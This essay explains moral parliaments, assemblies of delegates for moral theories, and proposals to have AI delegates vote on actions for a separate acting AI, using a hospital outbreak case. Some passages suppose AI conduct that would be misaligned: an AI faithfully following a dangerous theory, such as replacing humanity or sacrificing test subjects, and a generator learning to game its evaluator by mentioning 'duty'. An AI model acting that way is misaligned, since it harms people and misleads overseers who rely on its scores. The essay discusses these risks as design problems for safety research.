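# Simulated moral parliaments as a guide to AI action: how to build one and how to judge it

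## What a moral parliament is and why one might run inside an AI

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do without knowing which moral theory is correct. Every theory that the decision-maker finds at all plausible sends delegates to an imaginary assembly, and more probable theories send more delegates. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker acts on the outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested this in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord as a guide for a single person facing a hard choice. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have proposed running such an assembly inside an AI system, with AI models as the delegates and a separate AI carrying out their decisions, but most of this larger design has not been built.

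### Not knowing which theory is right

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct, as distinct from not knowing the facts. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, contrast not knowing whether it will rain, and so what to wear, with not knowing whether eating meat is wrong, and so what to have for dinner. Two people can agree on every fact about how pigs live and what they feel, and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat one. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) points out that moral uncertainty may persist even after every descriptive question has an answer.

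Moral uncertainty comes in degrees, usually measured by credence, the probability someone gives to a moral theory being true. A person might have a credence of 0.7 in one theory and 0.3 in another.

Three theories come up often in this literature. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Deontology is a family of theories in which some acts, such as lying or killing, are wrong even when they would have good consequences. In virtue ethics, the right act is the one a person of good character would choose.

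Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what a person does. They hold that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the common reply that nobody can simply look up the true principles and people have to decide anyway. This reply seems right for anyone building a machine, because an engineer who must ship a system with some moral policy in it gets no help from being told to use the correct one.

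### The simpler rules and where they break

Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with three older rules, using one example throughout. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four views: that only human welfare matters, that the welfare of vertebrates matters too (so pigs count and clams do not), that the welfare of all animals matters, and that eating pork is absolutely forbidden.

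| | Human welfare (0.4) | Vertebrate welfare (0.3) | All animal welfare (0.1) | No pork (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. Under this rule, Kira orders the pork pie. The rule is easy to apply, but its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism, and then notices that utilitarianism comes in ten versions, each equally plausible to her. Each version now has 0.09, so egoism is the favourite, and following the rule means doing something she is 90% sure is wrong. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in print, gave it up in 2022 for a different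 reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had found that it can recommend a series of actions that every theory the person takes seriously ranks as worse in expectation than another series open to her.

My Favourite Option fixes the counting problem. Under this rule, you add up credence across theories and choose the option most likely to be permissible. The linguine has a 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 chance of being permissible, compared with 0.4 for the pie and 0.3 for the curry, so Kira orders the linguine. But like My Favourite Theory, the rule ignores how much is at stake. It ranks an act with a 49% chance of being an atrocity above one with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong.

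The rule with the most support among philosophers puts the stakes in. Maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC, starts by giving each option a number on each theory for how good the option is, its choice-worthiness. One then multiplies each number by the credence in that theory, adds up, and takes the option with the highest total:

expected choice-worthiness of an option = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × the option's score on that theory)

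In an example from the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a murderer asks Alex where his friend Jordan is, and Alex can save Jordan by lying. Alex has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in deontology and 0.1 in contractarianism, the view that moral rules are the ones people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Lying scores +500, −1,000 and +100 on the three theories. Weighted by credence, the total is 300 − 300 + 10 = +10, so Alex lies. The textbook warns against reading much into so thin a margin. If the deontology score were −1,050 instead of −1,000, the total would be −5.

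That fragility points to the first of MEC's two big problems, intertheoretic comparison. MEC adds scores from different theories, so a number like the −1,000 has to be on a common scale, and there is no accepted way to build one. It is hard to say how the wrongness of a lie, for a deontologist, compares with the loss of a life, for a utilitarian. Some theories don't assign numbers at all, because they only rank acts or sort them into allowed and forbidden.

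The other problem is fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If that theory has a credence of one in a thousand, a drive that kills a thousand insects is as bad, in expectation, as one that kills a person. If a theory treats some act as infinitely bad, any credence in it above zero outweighs everything else.

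Defenders of MEC have tried to set a common scale statistically, for instance by rescaling each theory's scores so that all have the same spread. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an early attempt to bring these questions into machine learning, instead proposes a principle of "Proportional Say" for cases where nobody knows how the theories compare. Under this principle, a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. This points towards having the theories vote rather than adding up their scores.

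### The assembly that Bostrom and Ord imagined

Bostrom published the idea in 2009, in a blog post titled *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor, thought it "a bit under-determined", and asked readers for improvements.

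Bostrom illustrates the purpose of the bargaining with someone who has a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism, which says to maximise the sum of happiness. The egoists would win every issue in a plain majority vote. With bargaining, the utilitarians can concede the many issues they care little about in return for concessions on the few they care about a great deal. The person ends up living for himself and donating part of his income to research on existential risks.

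For this to work, the egoists need a reason to bargain, since they already have the votes. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as though the vote were a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This gives the egoists a reason to make concessions even to a small bloc. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes.

Newberry and Ord gave the idea its first formal statement twelve years later. They call the lottery rule proportional chances voting and keep Bostrom's change to it. They also specify that, before the vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They rely on common sense for how often the parliament should convene. It should meet for decisions with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options, and shouldn't try to settle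 a whole life's choices at once.

In Kira's case the assembly has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. We can't calculate the outcome exactly, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each group feels. But sixty delegates object strongly to the pie, the ten who count all animals also object strongly to the clams, and none object strongly to the curry, though few would rank it first. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the likely result. MEC would probably recommend it too, because much more is at stake for the animal views and the pork prohibition than for the view that favours the pie.

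The two methods can choose differently when the best compromise is merely decent. In an invented example, option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. Many people would pick C, since A and B are each close to unconscionable on a theory they take seriously. MEC can never pick C. With equal weights, A and B both score 5.5 and C scores 5, and shifting weight towards either theory raises the option it favours further above C. Changing the exchange rate between the theories has the same effect as changing the weights, so it doesn't help either. Delegates who fear the outcome of a lottery, however, have good reason to settle on C.

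Newberry and Ord claim that their parliament also avoids the problems of the older rules. Splitting utilitarianism into ten versions makes no difference if the ninety delegates vote the same way. Nobody has to compare one theory's numbers with another's. And a theory can't win extra seats by claiming higher stakes, which removes most of the problem of fanaticism. But these arguments are about an idealised assembly, and they depend on the delegates bargaining well.

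The drawback is that "moral parliament" is a vague term. It covers a family of procedures, and the results depend heavily on which rules are chosen. Newberry and Ord show this by describing rival approaches to moral uncertainty as parliaments. My Favourite Theory is an assembly in which the largest party rules alone. MEC is one in which every delegate honestly scores every option, nobody makes deals, and the highest total wins. Choosing the assembly's rules therefore means taking a side in the dispute about moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord concede that a fully specified parliament may be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government, and that separate votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

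Moral uncertainty also leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right will probably be unsure which rule for handling that uncertainty is right, and then unsure how to handle the further uncertainty. Brian Weatherson has argued that this defeats the whole project of accounting for moral uncertainty. Others answer that allowing for some of one's uncertainty is better than allowing for none, or that under certain assumptions the competing rules converge at higher levels of the regress. The more modest practical consequence for a builder is that installing a parliament is itself a bet on one contested rule.

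### How the idea reached AI

Someone who imagines a moral parliament has to play every delegate. In the textbook's example, Alex now has 60 utilitarian delegates, 30 deontologists and 10 contractarians. If nobody changes their mind, 70 vote for lying and 30 for telling the truth. But the deontologists might win over the contractarians, making the split 60 to 40, or someone might propose that Alex leave out the truth without telling an outright lie. Each of these is a reasonable guess, and Alex has only imagination to choose between them. People also tend not to imagine conclusions they dislike. The textbook suggests two remedies. One would be to hire diplomats, give each a moral theory to represent, and watch what they agree on. The other is to give the theories to AI systems.

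Apart from what AI offers a parliament, there are separate reasons to run a parliament inside an AI. They start from the danger of building one moral theory into a powerful system. A system that pursues a narrow goal with great skill may damage anything its designers forgot to mention. Philosophers have not converged on a theory that would make a safe goal, and users of the same system will hold different moral views. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* traces a related case to Kyle Bogosian, who argued in 2017 that disagreement about ethics makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and that, given this disagreement, any single theory picked for a machine is unlikely to be the right one. Bogosian's own remedy was MEC, however, so accepting that machines should allow for moral uncertainty does not commit anyone to a parliament.

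The moral parliament first appeared in the AI safety literature in an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). The appendix lists research directions that might reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and its section on moral decision-making includes one paragraph on an "automated moral parliament". Sub-agents would submit their decisions to an internal assembly that draws on the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders. A component that is unsure of its judgement could ask people for help. Hendrycks and Mazeika report no experiments, but they hope that such a system would be harder to game than a single moral theory and that it might restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could.

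By 2023 the proposal included an example of a deal that AI delegates might strike. The credences are 0.4 for utilitarianism, 0.3 for Kantianism (a form of deontology) and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity with digital minds that can be happier with fewer resources. The Kantians strongly oppose this, but have no particular interest in making people happy. So the utilitarians agree to leave humans alone, and in exchange the Kantians agree to maximise human wellbeing. The trade works because the two sides want different things. They would have much less to exchange if they wanted opposite things on a single question.

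In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) described a parliament of language models in which delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics edit one another's draft answers. They tested only the step that scores answers.

The textbook proposes the version that ties deliberation to action, and it outlines the core idea in a single paragraph. Developers would train AIs to act according to particular moral theories, and these delegates would discuss what to do, negotiate, and vote on a recommendation. The parliament would then instruct "a separate AI in the real world" to take certain actions over others. Because software can do this quickly, the parliament could guide decisions as events unfold, which an assembly of diplomats could not. The textbook describes the delegates both as trained to follow a theory and as instructed to represent one. These are different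 engineering tasks, and the textbook doesn't specify which method to use.

A moral parliament could also give seats to stakeholders instead of theories. For a decision about public transport, the delegates would represent residents, commuters and environmental groups. Designers could also require the system to negotiate in ordinary human language and keep the transcripts, so that people can check how it weighed different considerations.

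The textbook calls the design "speculative". It says that AIs may not understand the moral theories well enough to represent them, although more advanced systems might. It also describes problems with choosing the theories, since any selection may be subjective and politically charged, and with weighting them, since different stakeholders will want different weights. The theories are also open to interpretation, so two competent delegates for deontology could disagree about what it requires.

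Later work has made the worry about understanding more concrete but hasn't settled it. *MoralReason* (2025) trained language-model agents to apply utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning, using 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and reports that the agents also applied these frameworks in situations outside their training. A delegate would need roughly this ability. But Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may be a poor guide to moral competence, because they mostly check whether a model's answers match human judgements. A delegate could give the expected verdict on every test case and still argue badly for its theory in a negotiation.

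### From a situation to an action

Put together, these proposals describe a chain of six steps.

1. A situation arises that calls for a moral decision, and something in the system has to notice. A parliament that never convenes protects nobody, and one that convenes for every trivial choice is useless.
2. Someone or something lists the options. Philosophers usually take this list as given. A deployed system can't.
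3. The delegates deliberate. They argue for their theories, look for trades, and may propose options that were not on the list.
4. The delegates vote, under a rule fixed in advance. The textbook describes proportional chances voting as a real lottery, so that an AI facing a 60/40 split would follow the majority 60% of the time. Newberry and Ord would have the delegates expect a lottery and then take the option with the most votes.
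5. An instruction goes to the acting AI, the separate system that carries out what the parliament decides.
6. The system logs the deliberation, the vote, the instruction and what the acting AI did, so that people can inspect them later.

The textbook's paragraph covers the third, fourth and fifth steps, and its remarks on transcripts cover part of the sixth. It gives no method for the first two, where a failure is hard to fix in later steps. If the list of options lacks the best one, delegates can reason perfectly and still miss it, unless one of them thinks to add it. Turning the vote into action also needs care, because a parliament may vote for "share what is needed" and the acting AI must then decide what that means without the delegates.

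### The outbreak case

A single example will make the steps easier to follow. A hospital uses an AI agent to handle requests for patient records. An infection is spreading, and researchers who are trying to trace it ask the agent for data. They need an answer within the hour. The agent has three options:

- Option A releases the named records of the patients.
- Option B releases nothing without the patients' consent.
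- Option C releases counts of cases by ward, with no names.

The parliament has delegates for two theories, utilitarianism with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with a credence of 0.4. If it has 100 seats, utilitarianism gets 60 and deontology gets 40.

| | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A: named records | 1 | 0 |
| B: nothing without consent | 0 | 1 |
| C: counts by ward | 0.65 | 0.45 |

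The scores are stipulated, and a real system would need some way to produce them. A scores highest with the utilitarian delegates because names let the researchers trace contacts quickly and so prevent the most illness. The deontologists care most about the patients' consent, which A overrides, so they score it low. C gets a middling score on both theories. Counts by ward show the researchers where to look but not whom to call, and although they expose no one by name, the hospital is still using the patients' information without asking.

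Setting each theory's best option at 1 and its worst at 0 also implicitly treats the gap between A and B as equally large for both theories. This is one contestable answer to the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and a utilitarian who expected hundreds of deaths from a slow response would object.

Under My Favourite Theory, the hospital would release the names, since utilitarianism has the higher credence. A parliament might choose the same or settle on the ward counts, depending on how its delegates bargain and how it counts their votes. It also has to decide within the hour. Otherwise the researchers receive nothing, and the hospital has in effect chosen option B.

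## Choosing the theories and dividing the seats

Before the delegates can debate, a builder has to decide which theories get seats, how finely to divide those theories, whose credences set the number of seats each one gets, and when those numbers may change. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly skip these steps. Newberry and Ord, like proponents of rival approaches, take the credences as given, and they start with a parliament whose seats are already filled.

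### What a seat stands for

A label such as "deontology" is not enough to define a delegate. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable donors, faced this problem when it built its Moral Parliament Tool. Users of this website seat moral views in a parliament and see how it would divide a budget between charitable projects. Each delegate represents a "worldview", which is a set of numerical weights rather than a language model. The weights range from 0 to 1 and fall under five headings: which creatures matter, whether future people matter as much as present ones, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable.

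The tool's Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice but not pleasure, and is strongly averse to risk. Many Kantians would object to some of these settings. The team spent many hours on the settings, struggled to agree, and found that many worldviews could plausibly be represented in several ways. They also doubted whether deontologists fit the format, since a deontologist may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it has. When a language model acts as the delegate, builders don't have to specify the weights, but the model will determine any they leave unspecified.

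A theory with a seat must also apply to the cases that come up. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, says the moral rules an AI follows should at least be able to evaluate almost any action in almost any context, and the AI should be able to approximate the answer quickly enough to use it. He also says that virtue ethics has no widely accepted formulation that makes clear predictions about safety. A strict builder might leave it out for that reason, but this would tilt the parliament towards theories that are easy to write down, and that ease is no evidence that a theory is true.

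### Dividing a theory into versions

My Favourite Theory fails when we split utilitarianism into ten versions, because its choice depends only on which single theory has the largest credence. A parliament adds up the seats of all ten versions, so the split doesn't change their total.

The result can and should still change if the versions disagree. Suppose 20 of the 60 utilitarians in the outbreak case are rule utilitarians, who follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone accepted them. They might vote with the 40 deontologists to release nothing without consent, because they think patients stop confiding in hospitals that hand over records. That would turn the majority for releasing names into a 60–40 majority against it, a change that a builder who treated utilitarianism as one block would miss.

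Rounding can distort the allocation of seats. If credence is 0.1 in egoism and 0.09 in each of ten versions of utilitarianism, a ten-seat parliament that rounds down would have one egoist delegate and no utilitarians. Newberry and Ord suggest enlarging the parliament until every theory has a whole number of delegates. In software, it is simpler to run one delegate per theory and weight each delegate's vote by the credence in its theory.

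A bigger problem is that the argument about seat totals assumes a delegate's only power is its vote, when an AI delegate also argues, drafts and edits. In the outbreak case with one AI for each theory, utilitarianism has 60% of the votes, deontology has 40%, and each has half the speaking time. If we divide deontology into four versions with a credence of 0.1 each and give each version its own AI, the deontologists still have 40% of the votes, but they make four out of every five speeches. Under the procedure of Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, in which each delegate drafts an answer and every other delegate then edits it, they would also write four of the five drafts and make sixteen of the twenty edits.

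Whether this matters depends on how easily AI delegates are swayed by the amount they hear. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* lists as one drawback of in-person deliberation that certain participants can dominate it. This drawback concerns people and may not apply to language models. A builder could check by splitting one theory, rerunning the same case several times, and seeing whether the result changes.

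One fix is to allocate words, like votes, by credence. With 10,000 words available, each of the four deontologists gets 1,000, and splitting gains them nothing. But a theory with a credence of 0.01 gets only 100 words, which is hardly enough to explain an objection, and if the builder guarantees everyone 500 words, splitting can again gain a theory extra words. Another fix is to let related versions share one speaker, but then someone has to decide which versions are related, and a parliament was supposed to keep that question from mattering. The least bad arrangement is probably to allocate words by credence with a small guaranteed minimum, and to prevent anyone inside the parliament from creating new versions.

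### Whose credences?

The easiest source of credences is the developer, who can state actual ones and revise them for reasons. But many people would find this hard, and Rethink Priorities notes in a funding proposal for its tool that some users may not know how to specify their credences. Using the developer's numbers also assumes that one company's moral judgement should steer a system that many other people will use.

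Asking colleagues may not broaden the range of views much. Rethink Priorities reports a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About 67% identified most with utilitarianism and 12% with other forms of consequentialism, theories that judge acts by their consequences. Only 8% chose virtue ethics and 3.5% deontology.

Philosophers' answers are very different. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer. On ethics, 37.0% favoured virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism, and 18.2% gave some other answer. Counting only respondents who endorsed a single theory, the figures fall to 25.0% for virtue ethics, 19.7% for deontology and 21.4% for consequentialism.

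The table turns these surveys into seats by dropping the "other" answers and rescaling the rest to 100.

| Source of the seats | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, multiple answers allowed | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| Philosophers, single answers only | 32 | 30 | 38 |
| Effective altruists, 2019 | 87 | 4 | 9 |

Even the choice between the first two rows can change the decision. In the outbreak case, only utilitarianism and deontology have delegates. If utilitarianism takes the whole consequentialist share, the philosophers' figures give it 49 seats out of 100 when multiple answers count and 52 when they don't. If all delegates vote for the option their own theory prefers, the hospital withholds the records under the first count and releases the names under the second.

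MEC is steadier here, because the small difference between the two versions of the philosophers' figures doesn't change its result. With either version, the ward counts score highest, at about 0.55. With the developer's credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the named records score highest instead, at 0.60 against 0.57 for the ward counts.

Using philosophers' answers also has deeper problems. First, the share of philosophers who favour a theory is not a credence in that theory. If every philosopher had a credence of 0.4 in virtue ethics and 0.3 in each of the others, and each named only their favourite, the survey would show 100% support for virtue ethics. Second, the seats are supposed to track the truth, so the builder has to assume that philosophers' opinions do too. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim this, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

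The division of seats also depends on which philosophers one asks. Virtue ethics leads among philosophers in general, but D'Alessandro reads the same survey as showing that deontology is perhaps the most popular theory among ethicists. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions, so a builder who copies their list of answers gives Buddhist and Confucian ethics no seats of their own.

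Public opinion is the hardest source to turn into numbers. D'Alessandro thinks deontology is probably the most popular theory among the public too, but infers this from religion rather than from survey results. Most people are religious, D'Alessandro argues, and the major religions' ethics are largely deontological. The closest thing to direct evidence is *Legality and the Ethical Frameworks of U.S. Workers* (Dinkel and Lingwall, 2026), which surveyed 988 employed American adults in April and May 2025.

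When asked directly what matters in a dilemma at work, these people ranked company values, such as fairness and transparency, second only to legality and well above the other considerations. Dinkel and Lingwall use values to stand for virtue ethics, so a builder going by these answers would make virtue ethics the largest party. The survey also included an experiment in which participants saw ten pairs of decisions that a manager might make and chose the more ethical one in each pair. Each decision came with five randomly varied facts: whether it was legal, what it would do to the world, what would happen if every company did the same, and how it would affect profits and company values. Legality, which isn't a moral theory, had the strongest effect, and profits had the weakest. The effect of values was not always statistically distinguishable from the effects of the other moral considerations,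 so a parliament based on people's choices would differ from one based on their stated priorities.

Many people may not hold a single moral theory. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, describe a model in which people judge a situation by weighing the person's character, the act and the consequences together. On that model, everyone is partly a virtue ethicist, partly a deontologist and partly a consequentialist. *Surveying Ethics* (2022) tests a questionnaire that measures how far people prefer the precepts of each of these three theories, though its sample was American college students and online workers. A similar questionnaire, given to a representative sample, would be a better basis for dividing the seats than asking people to choose one theory.

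Views change, and the seats should presumably change with them. Among philosophers who answered both in 2009 and in 2020, Bourget and Chalmers found a swing of 4.4 points towards virtue ethics and 4.0 away from consequentialism. That is only a few seats per hundred in eleven years, so a parliament based on philosophers' views wouldn't need frequent updates. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two surveys' headline figures. The 2020 survey covered a much broader group, so a difference could reflect who answered rather than a change in views. A builder should therefore update the seats rarely, by a method fixed in advance, and keep the power to do so outside the parliament, because delegates who could reallocate seats would have a reason to give themselves more.

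### Seats for theories or seats for people

Using the public's views raises the question of what the seats represent. If theories hold the seats, each theory's share should reflect how likely it is to be right, but if stakeholders or cultures hold them, each group's share should reflect how much say it deserves. Proposals mix the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika's automated parliament drew on the ethical beliefs of stakeholders. Rethink Priorities presents seats as a user's credences, but models the effective altruism movement by giving each view roughly its share of the movement's members.

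The two kinds of seats should change for different reasons. A good new argument against utilitarianism should reduce the utilitarians' seats, but is no reason to take seats from patients. If the number of patients doubles, they may deserve more say, but utilitarianism is no more likely to be true. Mixing both kinds of seats can also count the same interests twice. A competent utilitarian delegate in the outbreak case already weighs the patients' welfare, so adding delegates for the patients gives that welfare extra weight unless the builder means their seats to protect something else, such as their right to be heard.

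The rules may also need to differ depending on whether the parliament models one person's uncertainty or represents real groups. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the rules in the tool, points out that for one person's uncertainty, the designer can assume that the theories know everything about one another and don't vote strategically. With real groups, it is less clear how much openness and goodwill to assume, and someone has to decide whether one party may extort concessions from another.

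Giving seats to cultures raises another problem, because a single culture contains utilitarians, deontologists and people who have never thought about either theory. A culture's delegate has to represent that disagreement or pick a side in it. For a system that many people will use, there is a reasonable case for giving the seats to theories, giving the delegates evidence about what the affected people want, and deciding separately whether any group should have a veto.

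### When a theory would be dangerous to follow

A theory might have a respectable credence even though an AI that followed it faithfully could cause a catastrophe. D'Alessandro argues that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, and he examines the risks of several of them. Deontology may seem an unlikely source of danger because it is popular, researchers already have formal logics for reasoning about duties, and many versions include strong rules against causing harm.

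Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, shows how a rule against harm can become dangerous. Everyone who is born suffers some harm, and nobody can consent to being born, so a strict enough rule against imposing harm without consent counts against having children. When a philosopher holds this view, it is only an unusual opinion, but a powerful AI might act on it.

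D'Alessandro's more general point is that following a moral theory and being safe are separate properties. A rude and dishonest chatbot that can only talk to a few researchers behaves immorally but is quite safe. A consequentialist AI that sacrifices human test subjects for a greater benefit may be following its theory perfectly. He gives four reasons to put safety first when the two conflict:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse extinction.
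- Even if an act is morally best, people may have good non-moral reasons to oppose it, such as wanting their long-term plans to succeed.
- There may be no objective moral truths for an AI to follow, whereas people certainly have practical reasons to protect humanity's future.
- Loyalty to humanity may itself be a moral reason to resist. Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought it would be right to fight them.

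D'Alessandro thinks safety should prevail when the risk of catastrophe is large enough, but he doesn't think it always comes first.

It is better to seat dangerous theories according to their credence and to place a limit on catastrophic actions outside the parliament, where no vote can lift it. Excluding such theories consistently might empty the parliament, because utilitarianism has dangerous versions too. Giving them fewer seats than their credence warrants would mean that seats no longer measure credence, and nobody could tell whether a theory had few seats because it was implausible or because it was dangerous.

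D'Alessandro's own analysis of trust supports this. To be confident that an AI is acting rightly, we would need to be confident that its moral rules are correct, that training instilled them reliably, that the AI applies them correctly, and that its shortcuts are accurate. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. A parliament addresses the first condition but does little about the other three.

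The danger also depends on the voting rule. If the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, a theory with one seat in a hundred can't win alone. If it runs a real lottery, that theory's delegate has a 1% chance of winning each vote and a 63% chance of winning at least once in a hundred votes.

### The same seats under different rules

Rethink Priorities showed how much the rules matter by running the same parliament under several of them. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds, roughly matching the survey of effective altruists, and the rest held views further from standard utilitarianism. The delegates divided money among nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risk reduction.

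| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting (delegates approve as many options as they like) | Spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace (each view spends its own share) and Nash bargaining (views can also make deals) | Spread most widely |

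The tool assumes that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last, which favors spreading money across projects, but the general pattern held without that assumption.

Changing the seats can affect the result less than one might think. Rethink Priorities' bioethics parliament began with equal seats for six views, including a libertarian one and one that prioritizes people in immediate danger. MEC gave slightly more than half of the infectious disease budget to vaccine projects. Adding utilitarians and "social engineers", who want to transform healthcare for the benefit of future societies, moved more money to vaccines, though "perhaps less dramatically than expected". This was a different parliament with different projects, so it isn't a controlled comparison between changing the seats and changing the voting rule. It does suggest that spending far more time on credences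 than on the voting rule is a mistake.

These results may not apply directly to an AI agent. The tool's delegates never talk to each other, and a budget is easier to split than a decision such as whether a hospital should release a name.

Factual estimates can matter as much as moral ones. One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for laws against threats to humanity's survival. With equal seats for every worldview and the default estimate of how much good it would do, it fared poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team made that estimate ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. The larger estimate didn't change the project's value under views on which only people alive today matter, since most of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet.

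### When the stakes turn out smaller than expected

If new facts can make a decision far more important under one theory than under another, perhaps they should also change how much influence that theory has. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a strange version of this problem in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), which applies the moral parliament to "astronomical waste", the enormous value lost if the universe's resources never support good lives. A total utilitarian cares about this a great deal. But other universes with far more resources might be possible, and ours would be tiny next to them.

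Suppose a parliament has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense morality. It doesn't yet know whether its universe is small or large, and thinks the two equally likely. For the utilitarians, the large universe offers 1,000 units of value and the small one offers 1, while for the common-sense delegates each offers 1. If each side has half the influence in both universes, the utilitarians expect 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 500 = 250.25 units, and the common-sense delegates expect 0.5.

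The utilitarians now propose a trade. They give up all influence in the small universe in return for 90% of it in the large one. Their expected value rises to 0.5 × 900 = 450, and that of the common-sense side rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Both sides should accept. Then the parliament learns that its universe is the small one. Under the deal, the utilitarians have no influence, although nobody has become less confident in utilitarianism.

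The argument is that a rational utilitarian would have made such a deal and should now act as if it were binding, even though nobody made it. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument.

For Newberry and Ord, a theory's power depends only on its credence, so learning the size of the universe changes nobody's seats. But this ignores a bargain that every delegate would have welcomed before learning the size. Honouring the bargain also has a drawback, because the result then depends on which possible universes the builder includes. If the builder adds one with vast enough resources, the utilitarians would trade away nearly all their influence in the others to gain more in that one.

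The same kind of trade looks sensible in the hospital. Before anyone knows how severe the next outbreak will be, the utilitarian delegates would give up their say in mild outbreaks for more say in severe ones, and deontologists who care equally about consent in both could agree. The hospital would then protect the records in a mild outbreak and release them in a severe one, which few people would find absurd. The hospital can expect to face both kinds of outbreak, so both sides get something from the deal, whereas Dai's utilitarians give up their influence in our universe and may never get anything back. A builder could reasonably allow trades across cases the system is likely to meet and refuse to enforce imaginary trades with universes it will never see.

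## Building a delegate for a moral theory

Once the builder has divided the seats, each theory needs an AI that can do four jobs. In the outbreak case, the deontological delegate should:

- propose options that nobody listed, such as texting the patients for consent and releasing the names of those who agree within the hour
- score any option by its theory, including options that other delegates invent
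- recognise an acceptable concession
- give reasons that come from its theory.

A delegate needs accurate scores to recognise a concession. If it expects a lottery, it has a 40% chance of option B, which it scores at 1, and a 60% chance of option A, which it scores at 0, so the lottery is worth 0.4 to it. It scores the ward counts at 0.45, so it should accept them, but the margin is only 0.05.

A delegate should learn a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts, because different theories often reach the same verdict. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give the example of a Kantian and a utilitarian who both refuse to deceive a friend. The Kantian refuses because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian refuses because the lie would reduce overall welfare. They disagree only when a lie would save a life.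 A delegate that had learned only the verdict would have no basis for deciding when to change its answer.

### Three models in one delegate

Ouwerx and colleagues divide the work between three models.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Planned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A question | An answer that fits its theory | Reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty the lower its own evaluator scores the answer |
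| Modifier | Another delegate's answer | An edited version | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for serving its own theory while staying acceptable to the others |
| Evaluator | A question and an answer | A score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer fits the theory | Learns first, from answers that people have scored |

The whole delegate depends on the evaluator, because its scores train the other two parts and help pick the final answer. If the deontological evaluator gives high marks to any answer that mentions duty, the generator will learn to mention duty, and nothing inside the delegate will reveal the mistake. A builder should therefore have people, or a different model, check a sample of the scores.

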